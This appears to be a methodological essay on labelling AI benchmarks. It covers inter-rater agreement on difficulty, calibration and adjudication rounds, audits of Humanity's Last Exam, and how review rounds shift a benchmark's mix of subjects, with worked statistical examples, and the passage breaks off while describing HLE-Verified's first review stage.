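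Suppose two raters each call 30 items easy, 40 medium and 30 hard, and agree on 80 of the 100. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 regardless of how far apart their labels are on the other 20 items, but weighted kappa depends on that distance.

| The 20 disagreements | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one level apart | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| All between easy and hard | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

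A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which weights they used.

### Published agreement on difficulty labels

Benchmark papers often report how well annotators agree on answers, but less often how well they agree on difficulty. Pall had a second person answer 180 IndiaFinBench questions, and the answers matched the references 86.1% of the time. This supports the answer key but doesn't show whether another person would rate the same questions as hard.

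*TLA+-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can turn descriptions of software systems into a formal language called TLA+. It reports that two annotators independently relabelled the difficulty of 50 items on a three-level scale, with a kappa of 0.8 and a weighted kappa of 0.85. The standard error of the unweighted kappa is about 0.07 if the levels were equally common.

The two annotators were close collaborators, as the paper acknowledges, and may have shared habits that outsiders would not. Their rubric also ties difficulty to the language features in each specification, which are fairly easy to identify. The high kappa shows that they applied the rubric consistently, but the rubric may still miss some of what makes a specification hard to write.

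Some studies compare each rater with a reference and present the result as agreement between raters. Javaji and Zhu divided their statements among three students and compared each student's ratings with the dataset's existing labels. They obtained kappas of 0.695, 0.712 and 0.511, and reported the average of 0.639 as "inter-annotator agreement". But no two students rated the same statement, so we can't tell from these results how often the students would have agreed with each other.

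The students could have agreed with each other much less. Suppose the existing labels are correct, the three levels are equally common, and each student makes random, independent mistakes. Two students who each have a kappa of 0.64 with the existing labels would then have a kappa of only about 0.41 (0.64²) with each other. If they made the same mistakes, their kappa with each other could be higher than 0.64.

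The rubric may have caused some of the mismatches. The dataset's advanced chemistry statements include one that describes zeolites as microporous minerals used as adsorbents and catalysts. The students' checklist covers major theories and frontier research first, then formulas, quantitative laws and laboratory tools. The zeolite statement mentions none of these, so a student who followed the checklist closely would probably label it basic. The disagreement would then come from two different definitions of difficulty rather than carelessness.

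In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), six people judged whether 240 questions were easy or hard. On average, they matched an automatic method's labels for 68% of the easy questions and 74% of the hard ones. Mozafari and colleagues infer that people recognise hard questions more consistently, but people who answer "hard" more often would produce the same pattern. Measuring consistency between people also requires comparing their answers with each other.

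### Whether ratings predict failure

Even if raters agree, their ratings may not match how often people or models fail. Pall expected accuracy on IndiaFinBench to fall from easy to medium to hard items, but it did so for only 3 of 12 models. Three levels can be ordered in six ways, so if the labels were unrelated to accuracy, about two of the 12 models would show the expected order by chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 83.1% on easy items to 68.8% on hard ones. The drop is a little over two standard errors, which is weaker evidence of a real difference because it is the largest drop among 12 models. The model's low scores are also largely due to the scoring method, which compared the text of each response with the reference answer. It scored 76.1% overall by this method but 94.8% when a second model judged the responses, so the drop on hard items could partly reflect longer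 responses that didn't match the reference format.

The result is still weak evidence against rating difficulty in general. There are only 64 hard items, and a score of 80% on them has a standard error of five points, so a modest decline could go undetected. The types of question also differ. In 62 items, the model must decide whether two regulatory passages contradict each other, and the answer is "no" in 53 of them. These items could count as hard under the definition because each involves two regulations, yet a model that always answers "no" would get 85% of them right.

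*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a clearer relationship between difficulty and accuracy on French trivia questions. Models averaged 60% on beginner questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones. But on the topics where models were weakest, their accuracy stayed close to random guessing at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse as the level rose.

Other comparisons also suggest that difficulty for people is an imperfect guide to difficulty for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from models' answers with an item response model and found that these estimates correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that went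 unsolved in all three human attempts, so a set of puzzles chosen because people fail them would still be fairly easy for that model.

People also struggle to predict when people they know well will fail. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students would do on a 50-question science test, which 724 students took. The teachers' predictions were more accurate for the whole group than for borderline students, but not very accurate for either. The teachers were answering a precise question about students they knew, and someone rating a benchmark's difficulty for unfamiliar models usually lacks both advantages.

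Teachers can be poor at predicting exact success rates and still put questions in roughly the right order. Hoffman et al. (2010) gave judges a scale marked with test questions of known difficulty. The judges' average ratings correlated with observed difficulty at 0.65 to 0.73. Overestimating every success rate by 20 points would not lower a correlation, because the order stays the same.

A team that wants to split its questions into an easier half and a harder half only needs experts to rank them correctly by difficulty. But if it wants half the questions to be ones that most chemistry students fail, it needs accurate failure rates, which Impara and Plake's results suggest experts may not be able to supply.

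### Models as raters

A single model can rate the difficulty of every item at low cost. Minami and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same criteria as their experts. The experts put most questions at levels 2 and 3, but GPT-5 spread its labels about evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, so it rated the benchmark as harder than the experts did.

Minami and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't distinguish the middle levels and assigned them more or less at random, and that it may have overrated the difficulty of long questions full of equations. But an even spread of labels is not evidence of random choice, because a rater that ordered the questions perfectly and then cut them into three equal groups would produce the same spread.

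GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction on programming problems, underestimating the hard ones. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked it to label 1,825 problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Of the 385 problems the site rates hard, it labelled 321 easy, 43 medium and 21 hard. A team that relied on these labels would conclude that it had almost no hard problems and might spend its budget writing more.

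The test put GPT-4o at a disadvantage because Tabib and Deedar had removed numerical details such as the maximum size of the input. Input size affects difficulty because a simple method that works for a list of 100 numbers can be far too slow for a list of a million. A smaller statistical model reached 86% accuracy, against GPT-4o's 38%, but it had those details and also the share of submissions that pass. That share is a measure of observed difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model was better at judging a problem from its text.

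Two models can also rate the difficulty of the same material very differently. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) had two models sort 10,004 English sentences into the six levels of the CEFR, a standard scale for language learners. Given the same descriptions of the levels, Qwen3 put 436 sentences at the second-highest level and gpt-oss-120b put only 29 there, a 15-fold difference. Ehara notes that science and mathematics don't yet have a difficulty scale as well established among human raters as the CEFR.

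Models are only modestly better at predicting their own failures. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.185), but they identified some of the hardest tasks. Accuracy was about 67% in the quarter of cases the models rated easiest and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest.

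Mozafari and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty by having a model list plausible wrong answers and score how convincing each one is. The question counts as easier if one wrong answer stands out and harder if many are about equally convincing. On four sets of questions, the resulting difficulty scores tracked the number of models that answered correctly more closely than a model's direct ratings of difficulty did. The method needs questions with a limited range of plausible answers, so it suits a question about a capital city better than a request for a proof.

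### Noise or information

Some disagreements come from mistakes, but others reflect real differences between raters or between the people they have in mind.

| Cause of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Different meanings of "hard" | One rater counts steps and another considers how rare the knowledge is |
| Different people in mind | One rater imagines an optics student and another a string theorist |
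| Vague boundaries | Raters must separate "somewhat" tedious steps from "considerably" tedious ones |
| Slips | A tired rater misses a condition in the question |

Teams often treat all of these as noise. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Each item has one true difficulty level.
2. A rating is that level plus an error.
3. Different raters' errors are independent, so they tend to cancel out.

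If all three hold, disagreement measures error, and a team should reduce it by combining more ratings or settling disputes.

The first premise holds only if the team specifies which group the difficulty ratings are for, since failure rates differ between groups. If one rater gives an optics problem a 2 for optics students and another gives it a 4 for string theorists, both may be right, and the average of 3 may be inaccurate for either group.

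There is good evidence that errors cause some of the disagreement. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) studied people marking passages in medical abstracts. Average agreement was 0.57 to 0.74 between medical experts and 0.41 to 0.52 between crowdworkers, depending on the type of passage. Experts may agree more partly because they learned the same conventions, but their knowledge probably also prevents some mistakes.

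The third premise is the weakest. Three physicists who all know a shortcut will all underrate a problem for people who don't know it. If each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two raters' errors have a correlation of $r$, the average of $n$ ratings has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If raters' errors are independent, averaging three ratings cuts the error variance to a third of a single rating's. If the correlation $r$ between raters' errors is 0.5, averaging three ratings cuts the variance only to two thirds, and no number of raters can bring it below half.

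The opposing view is that disagreement is useful information about an item. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026), for example, counts disagreement between annotators as one kind of evidence that an item is difficult. If that evidence were reliable, a team could find hard items by looking for disputed ones.

*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) tested this idea with 11 indicators of difficulty and 29 models. The study looked at disagreement about the answers themselves, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, and did not collect difficulty ratings. Models tended to fail more often where people disagreed, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between human disagreement and the models' failure rate was 0.33 to 0.40 on one set of sentence pairs, 0.12 to 0.22 on another, and 0.12 to 0.19 on a set of sentences labelled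 for sentiment. The models were small classifiers, and Mickus and colleagues accept that more accurate ones might follow human disagreement more closely.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many results on the automatic grading of short student answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with each other and how well models matched them. It recommends using human agreement to check label quality, not to predict model performance. Items that annotators disagree on are therefore a poor substitute for items that models have been shown to fail.

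Sentences that annotators disagree about can still be useful for training. Yang and colleagues removed disputed sentences from a model's training data. Removing a few did no harm, but removing more lowered the model's performance faster than removing sentences that crowdworkers had found difficult. If the disputed sentences had contained only noise, removing them should not have lowered performance.

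Disagreement is also harder to blame on a few careless annotators when it persists with new ones. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging which stories are similar, two teams relabelled small samples of the data. Their agreement, at 0.31 and 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about as low as the original annotators'. One team found many of the difficult examples ambiguous.

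A team can partly separate noise from real differences by asking the same people to rate some items again a few weeks later. If a physicist rates an optics problem 2 the first time and 4 the second, with no new information, the difference is noise. If optics specialists consistently rate it 2 and string theorists 4, the groups really do differ, and the team has to decide which group the benchmark's difficulty ratings should describe. The team needs to keep the individual ratings to see these differences, since a median of 3 could come from ratings of 3, 3 and 3 or from 1, 3 and 5.

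## How multi-round annotation works

When annotators disagree about an item, a team can collect more labels, ask someone to settle the dispute, rewrite the instructions or rewrite the item. Benchmark papers call all of these multi-round annotation, but they correct different problems.

| Procedure | What a further round can change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The guidelines | Whoever writes the guidelines |
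| Independent labels with adjudication | An item's label | The majority, or an adjudicator |
| Review and revision | The item's wording and reference answer | The benchmark's organizers |
| Audit with a right of reply | The estimated error rate, and the sampled items found to be wrong | The auditors, after hearing from the item's author |

Many benchmarks combine several of them. None fills an empty cell unless the team also commissions new items.

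### Calibration rounds

Calibration takes place before the main labelling and usually goes like this:

1. The team writes guidelines and gives two or more annotators the same small batch of items.
2. Each annotator labels the batch alone.
3. The team compares the labels and discusses the disagreements with the annotators.
4. The team rewrites the guidelines wherever they caused a disagreement.
5. The annotators label a new batch under the new guidelines.

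The team repeats these steps until agreement is high enough. Each round needs a new batch, because annotators would remember the items they had just discussed.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) describes pilots of this kind. The benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to a request about an image. For part of it, three annotators judged whether each response was correct. In the pilots, some annotators objected to details they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions limited them to major errors, including major omissions. For example, a response that said only "this is a photo of a person" would now fail if the request was for a long caption. The share of responses on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%.

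To see what this could mean for accuracy, suppose each annotator is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. All three agree when they are all right or all wrong, which has probability

$$p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

This is 61% when $p$ is about 85% and 75% when $p$ is about 91%, so the new instructions may have made each annotator more accurate.

But by the same formula, annotators who ignored the responses and each said "correct" at random with probability $p$ would agree equally often. Raising the share of "correct" verdicts from 85% to 91% would then improve agreement by the same amount with no gain in accuracy. Nothing so extreme happened here, since the experts in the final annotation rejected about 40% of the knowledge and mathematics responses they checked. Still, annotators who are told to overlook small errors have less to disagree about, which probably explains some of the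 rise in agreement.

Calibration can also succeed without a rise in agreement. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise mental health crises in social media posts. Two mental health professionals independently labelled 60 posts in each of three rounds. Between rounds, the team discussed disagreements and refined the categories. By the third round, annotators also had to mark whether a crisis was past or ongoing. A post could have several labels, so the main measure of agreement was overlap, the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number that at least one chose.

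| Round | Labels available | Average overlap | Mean kappa | Mean AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Overlap hardly changed, and with 60 posts per round its standard error is probably about 0.05. But the task had become harder, because two people who agree that a post describes self-harm can still disagree about whether the self-harm is past or ongoing. Keeping about the same overlap with more than twice as many labels may be progress. Merging the 15 labels back into the original categories and recalculating the overlap would give a fairer comparison.

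The two chance-corrected measures of agreement conflict, and neither is conclusive. Some of the 15 labels appeared only once or twice in a batch, too rarely for kappa to be reliable. For past self-harm, kappa was slightly below zero, while AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels, was 0.93. But splitting categories into rarer ones also raises AC1, because annotators agree on a rare label mostly by not applying it.

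Byun and colleagues judged the guidelines stable after the third round. From the fourth round on, only one professional labelled each post, so the agreement figures apply to the 180 calibration posts and not to the labels in the finished benchmark.

### Independent labels and adjudication

In this procedure, the guidelines stay fixed and the team tries to get each label right. Two or more annotators label the same item without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, the team accepts the label. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote or sends the item to an adjudicator, who may see the competing labels and the reasons for them.

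Suppose a label has two possible values, and three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6\%$$

Another version asks for a third opinion only when the first two annotators disagree. Both are right on 64% of the items, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the other 32%. If the third person is also right 80% of the time, accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6%, the same as for the vote, but with an average of 2.32 labels per item instead of three. An adjudicator who is right 95% of the time raises accuracy to 94.4%. Even a perfect adjudicator could not get past 96%, because the adjudicator never sees the items that both annotators got wrong.

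These gains depend on annotators making different mistakes. If all three are wrong about the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

Real annotators are usually somewhere in between, since some items mislead most people. Suppose each annotator is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a common misconception makes the wrong label attractive. Each annotator's overall accuracy is still 80%. The majority vote is right on 99.3% of the ordinary items but on only 10.4% of the misleading ones, which gives

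$$0.8 \times 99.3\% + 0.2 \times 10.4\% \approx 81.5\%$$

The vote has lost nearly all its benefit and has made the labels on the misleading items worse. More annotators of the same kind would not help, but one who knows about the misconception would.

*MAMath-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) combined independent review with adjudication on 1,003 mathematics problems. Annotators had divided each reference solution into steps called milestones. The researchers had also planted a defect in 203 of the solutions, such as a missing step or two steps in the wrong order. Eight graduate students, working in pairs, reviewed the milestones and defects without knowing where a problem came from or what the study was meant to show. When their annotations differed, two professors discussed the item until they agreed.

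The review did not cover difficulty labels directly, but it could change them, because the benchmark's three levels depend partly on the number of milestones. Easy problems have one to three milestones, medium problems four to six, and hard problems six to 20, so a problem with six fits both medium and hard. The number also depends on how finely someone divides a solution. If the professors decided that two of a problem's four milestones were one step, the problem would fit the range for easy problems.

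Teams can also use models to choose which labels need a second look. Byun and colleagues had a senior psychologist re-examine 131 test posts, out of 600, on which the human labels differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude models. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it misses any that the people and the models share.

It can also favour the models used in the search. Claude's score rose whenever the psychologist changed a label to match its answer, but the psychologist did not review posts where only some other model disagreed with the human label. Claude Sonnet 4 got 107 posts wrong in the final scoring. If the same outputs were used for the search and the scoring, and both models had disagreed with the label on all 131 posts, the psychologist must have changed at least 24 labels to match Claude's answer. Those 24 changes would have raised Claude's score by four percentage points.

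### Why labelling comes before discussion

Annotators are no longer independent if they talk before they label or can see each other's labels. Suppose again that two annotators are each right 80% of the time on a label with two equally common values, and that an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time settles their disagreements. In one arrangement the annotators work separately, and in the other the second annotator sees the first one's label and copies it half the time.

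| | Working separately | Second annotator copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 68% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Accuracy after adjudication | 94.4% | 87.2% |

Copying makes the agreement figures look much better but the final labels worse. The second annotator is as accurate as before but repeats many of the first one's mistakes, and the adjudicator never sees these because the two labels match. Copying can be unintentional. Someone who has just read that a question is "medium" may find it easier to think of reasons why it is medium, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

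Discussion is still useful after each annotator has recorded a label, because one may have missed a condition in the question that another can point out. The team keeps the original labels so it can measure how much the annotators agreed before they could influence each other, and see who changed their mind.

Two procedures that are much older than AI benchmarks use this order. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi procedure in the 1950s to combine the estimates of experts:

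1. A facilitator sends each expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately.
2. The facilitator sends back an anonymous summary of the answers, such as the median and the spread, often with some of the reasons.
3. Each expert answers again and is free to change the estimate or keep it.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle.

The answers are anonymous, so an unknown researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. The experts still influence each other through the summary, so only their first answers are independent. An expert far from the median may move towards it because the reasons are good, or only because being the odd one out is uncomfortable.

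In the Angoff procedure for setting exam pass marks, each judge estimates the chance that a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly, then adds up the estimates to get a proposed pass mark. On a three-question exam, estimates of 80%, 60% and 40% give a proposal of 1.8 marks. Exam boards often run the procedure in rounds. The judges first estimate alone, then see each other's figures and discuss them, and then estimate again. The pass mark is usually the average of the final proposals.

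Between rounds, Angoff judges may also see how real candidates did on each item. These results can correct a mistake that all the judges share, which discussion alone is unlikely to do. For example, the physicists who rated QuantumBench could have discussed the question about a rotating system at length and still thought it was easy, but the models' 29% accuracy would have given them a reason to reconsider. However, a rating made after seeing the failure rate is no longer independent evidence of difficulty.

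### Review and revision in Humanity's Last Exam

In review and revision, reviewers criticise an item and its author rewrites it, as in journal peer review. HLE's organizers used this procedure on the roughly 13,000 questions that had passed their screening against leading models. Phan and colleagues describe two rounds.

1. The contributor submits a question with its answer and a written solution.
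2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field score the question from 0 ("discard") to 5 ("top-notch"), or mark it as unsure, and write feedback.
3. The contributor revises the question in response.
4. In the second round, organizers and selected reviewers score the question again, on a new scale from 0 to 6, after looking at the first-round feedback.
5. The organizers decide which questions to approve.

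The organizers asked new reviewers to study at least ten reviewed examples before they started, which provided some calibration. For the second round, they chose people whose first-round reviews had been especially thorough.

Reviewers mainly checked whether a question was precise, original, hard enough and limited to one right answer. They were also supposed to check that the proposed answer made sense, but weren't expected to if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organizers expected a review to take three to five minutes on average. A question that needed an hour of calculation could therefore pass both rounds without anyone except its author solving it.

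The time required helps to explain this rule. Giving each of 13,000 questions one to three reviews of three to five minutes takes between 650 and 3,250 hours. Having one expert spend an hour solving each question would have taken 13,000 hours. The organizers could have limited this full check to questions that survived the first round, but even 2,500 questions would have taken 2,500 hours and required the right specialist for each.

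The second round depended on the first. Its reviewers could see the earlier feedback, and their scoring guide linked the two scales. According to the guide, a question good enough to include usually had a 3 from the first round, and a top question usually had a 4 or 5. This makes sense for picking the best questions quickly. But agreement between the rounds would be weak evidence that either was right, because the guide encouraged reviewers to follow the earlier scores.

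Revision can also change how difficult a question is. The reviewers' instructions warn that models often get a question right once its mathematical formatting is fixed, or once someone has turned an image into text. Such a question may have been hard only because its content didn't reach the models clearly. A revised question therefore has to go through the model test again.

### Audits with a right of reply

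An audit measures how many errors remain after the other procedures. The team draws a sample of finished items and asks outside experts to check them thoroughly. If an auditor disputes an item, its author can reply, and the auditor can withdraw the objection. The team then uses the number of remaining objections to estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark.

HLE's organizers ran two main audits before release, each on 200 questions, with experts from leading American research universities. They used the first to identify which kinds of question tended to be imprecise. The warning signs included open-ended wording, answers that depended on rounding, and authors with few accepted questions. The organizers then searched the rest of the benchmark for questions with similar problems and removed or revised them. After the second audit, on a new sample, they estimated that experts disagree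 with 15.4% of the public set.

If that figure comes from the second 200 questions alone, its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%. Phan and colleagues give no comparable figure for the first audit, so it is unclear how much the clean-up helped.

Auditing a sample also misses most errors. If experts would dispute 15.4% of all 2,500 questions, that is about 385 questions, and a sample of 200 would contain only about 31 of them. After release, the organizers offered rewards to anyone who reported a major error. They also had students from top American universities fully solve a sample of questions. Finding all the remaining errors would require checking every question, which is closer to what the later project HLE-Verified attempted.

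The right of reply matters because the author may know more about the question than the auditor. Some HLE questions draw on the author's own experiments, which an auditor can't easily look up. In some multiple-choice questions, the task is to choose the most plausible option, and an auditor who expects a perfect answer could mistakenly object that none of the options is perfect.

But authors reply only when an auditor objects, so their replies can remove false alarms but can't reveal wrong answers that the auditor accepted. Authors also have a reason to defend their questions, since having one accepted made them co-authors of the paper. The 15.4% could therefore underestimate the share of wrong answers, though mistaken objections by the experts would raise it.

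The disagreement rate a team reports can depend on how it counts reviewers' objections. After outside researchers questioned HLE's science answers, the organizers had several reviewers check each question in a set covering biology, chemistry and health. They put the disagreement rate at about 18%, but it would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected.

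Acting on any single objection produces many false alarms, while requiring a majority misses many real errors. Suppose three reviewers check each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. At least one reviewer will object to 14.3% of the sound questions, but two or more will object to only 0.7%. If each reviewer notices a real error only half the time, at least one will catch 87.5% of the errors, but a majority will catch only 50%.

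Phan and colleagues favour several reviewers and a reply from the author. They report cases in which only one reviewer knew of a crucial fact or a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Similarly, only one reviewer could know of a paper that refutes it. The reasons for a lone objection are therefore worth reading, but a vote count leaves them out.

### Does more agreement mean more accuracy?

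Rising agreement is reasonable evidence that labels are getting better if annotators work independently and their mistakes are unrelated, because two people who make unrelated mistakes can agree often only if both are usually right. Multi-round annotation tends to weaken both conditions, since annotators share guidelines and discussions and sometimes see each other's answers. Even so, teams often treat rising agreement as proof that their labels are improving.

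Deferring to a senior annotator can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose a professor who is right 90% of the time discusses items with two students who are each right 80% of the time. If the students always defer, the group agrees on every item and is right 90% of the time. If all three vote independently, they are unanimous on only 58% of the items, but the majority is right 92.8% of the time. The team can avoid this problem by having the students record their labels before the discussion and then counting those labels.

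Some procedures continue until everyone agrees. When HLE's auditors flagged an error, the question went back and forth between them, its author and the organizers until they reached consensus. This may well be the best way to settle a technical dispute, but the final agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because the process doesn't stop without it. Only the arguments and the labels assigned before the discussion can provide that evidence.

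Guidelines can also make agreement easier by narrowing the question. If a team defines a hard item as one with at least four steps, annotators will probably agree more often, but they will be counting steps instead of predicting whether a model will fail.

*CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) used repeated checks on its difficulty labels. The benchmark has about 15,000 questions on whether the images and text in product listings contradict each other, divided into three levels. Perception questions need one basic skill, such as reading a brand name, integration questions combine two or three, and reasoning questions require the model to put several clues together. Three models voted on each question's level, then experts made the final decision using a rubric, overruling the models in 18% of cases. The team also compared labels across batches, over several rounds, to stop annotators'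 standards from drifting.

If the experts saw the models' vote before deciding, anchoring may explain some of the 82% of cases in which they accepted it. Having them label a sample without seeing the votes would show how large this effect is.

Annotators agreed 92.6% of the time on a tenth of the data, with a kappa of 0.88, although this agreement may cover answers as well as difficulty levels. The labels were probably applied consistently. We can check whether they match observed difficulty by averaging the published scores for the tasks at each level.

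| Level | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (6 tasks) | 92.8% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Integration (4 tasks) | 94.7% | 85.2% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning (5 tasks) | 88.5% | 69.8% | 73.1% |

Reasoning questions are the hardest for people, Gemini and GPT-4.1, as intended. Integration questions are supposed to be harder than perception questions, but they are slightly easier for people and Gemini, and clearly easier for GPT-4.1. Answer format explains part of this, because one integration task is a yes/no question that almost everyone gets right. Without it, people do about equally well at both levels. More consistency checks would not have revealed the problem, because an annotator can apply the rubric perfectly and still put an easy question at the integration level.

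Agreement can rise even when annotators haven't learned anything between rounds. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). On 220 texts, one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Four months later, two of the annotators rescored those texts, mixed with 30 less disputed ones. They didn't discuss the texts, and nobody told them that most had caused disagreement.

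The correlation between the two annotators' scores on these 250 texts rose from at most 0.24 in the first round to 0.68 in the second. But the team had chosen most of the texts because their first scores clashed. Some of those scores were probably flukes, caused by a lapse of attention or by the texts the annotator had just read. A fluke is unlikely to happen twice on the same text, so new scores would agree better even if the annotators were no more careful. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The same two annotators' correlation on all 1,000 texts had been 0.63, so the second round mostly brought agreement on these texts up to the pair's usual level.

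Chance does not explain all of the original disagreement. A fourth annotator later scored every text. Her scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with the first three annotators' original scores across the full set, but at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the two annotators' new scores on the rescored texts. The new scores had not been selected for disagreement, so these texts are probably harder to place on the scale.

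A team that rescores only its disputed items will therefore almost always see agreement improve. To measure how much of the improvement comes from better guidelines, the team could split the disputed items at random, have annotators rescore half under the old guidelines and half under the new ones, and compare agreement on the two halves.

To measure accuracy, a team needs something to compare the labels with. To check reference answers, it can mix in items whose answers it already knows, including some with planted errors like those in MAMath-Bench, and count how many the annotators get right in each round. To check difficulty labels, it can give a sample of items to the people or models whose performance the labels are supposed to predict. If the second-round labels predict their failures better than the first-round labels did, the second round made the labels more accurate, whether or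 not the annotators agree more.

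## How review rounds change the mix of questions

Reviewers who find a bad question often delete it. If they delete more questions in one subject than in another, a benchmark that started with equal numbers of questions in each subject becomes unbalanced, even if every deletion was justified.

### Losses that compound

Suppose a team collects 500 mathematics items and 500 medical items and reviews them in three rounds. In each round, 90% of the remaining mathematics items and 70% of the remaining medical items pass.

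| | Mathematics | Medicine | Medicine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After round 1 | 450 | 350 | 44% |
| After round 2 | 405 | 245 | 38% |
| After round 3 | about 365 | about 172 | 32% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of medical to mathematics items by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A model that gets 80% in mathematics and 60% in medicine would score 70% on the original set and 73.6% on the final one, assuming its accuracy within each subject stays the same.

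The example also shows how to spot a review that deletes too much. If 30% of the medical items were flawed and reviewers caught all of them in the first round, later rounds would remove nothing, and medicine's share would stay at about 44%. When a subject keeps losing 30% per round, either reviewers are missing many flaws each time, the criteria keep changing, or reviewers are deleting sound items. The team can find out which by rechecking a sample of the deleted items.

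### Why rejection rates differ

Some subjects contain more mistakes than others. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, but in virology they found errors in 57 of the 100. Many of the virology answers were wrong, even for simple questions, perhaps because they were copied incorrectly from a textbook.

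Deleting those 57 questions leaves 43, too few to rank strong models. Llama 3.1 405B came 16th on virology as a whole and joint first on the sound questions, but there it got only one more answer right than the models in joint fifth place, with 40 out of 43 (93%) against their 39 (91%).

Reviewers also agree more in some subjects than in others. When Gema and colleagues compared annotators' judgements of whether a question had an error, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. If every reviewer must approve an item, subjects with less agreement will lose more items, including some sound ones.

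Automated checks can be just as uneven. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies a model's answer only if it can verify the reasoning. On 65 questions from GPQA Diamond, it certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. A team that kept only the certified questions would cut organic chemistry from 34% of the set to 21% and raise general physics from 11% to 21%. The samples are small, but the difference between the two fields is too large to be mostly luck.

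The number of questions a subject loses also depends on whether reviewers check that subject. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, the research organization FutureHouse examined HLE's biology and chemistry questions, concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, and released a smaller vetted set. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, lists 445 HLE questions in those two subjects. Deleting 29% of them would lower the subjects' combined share of HLE from 17.8% to 13.3%. Physics would lose no questions because the review didn't cover it, although *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later reported wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 HLE physics questions.

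Those 99 questions came from a set of 228. The researchers first dropped questions with images, leaving 178, then multiple-choice questions, leaving 144, and finally questions that didn't need several steps of physical reasoning. Each step suited their study of model reasoning, but a score on the remaining questions would be weak evidence of how well a model handles physics with diagrams or recalls facts.

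A rule that keeps an item only if two experts independently reach the reference answer also favours easy items over hard ones and multiple choice over short answers. Suppose each expert solves 95% of sound easy items and 60% of sound hard ones. About 90% of the easy items and 36% of the hard ones then survive, so a set that was half hard becomes 29% hard. If the hard items offer four options, lucky guesses raise each expert's success rate on them to 70%, and 49% survive.

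### HLE-Verified

A team can also repair items instead of deleting them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on all 2,500 HLE questions. They work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. They reviewed each item's problem, final answer and rationale (the written solution) separately, so that an error in one part didn't lead them to reject the others.

The first stage decides whether an item can stay as it is:

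1. Outside experts in the subject judge the problem, the answer and the rationale separately.
2. Several AI models attempt the item, with eight tries each, and a program compares their answers with the reference.
3. Internal experts weigh this evidence and keep the item only if the problem and answer both look sound and there is no serious ambiguity.

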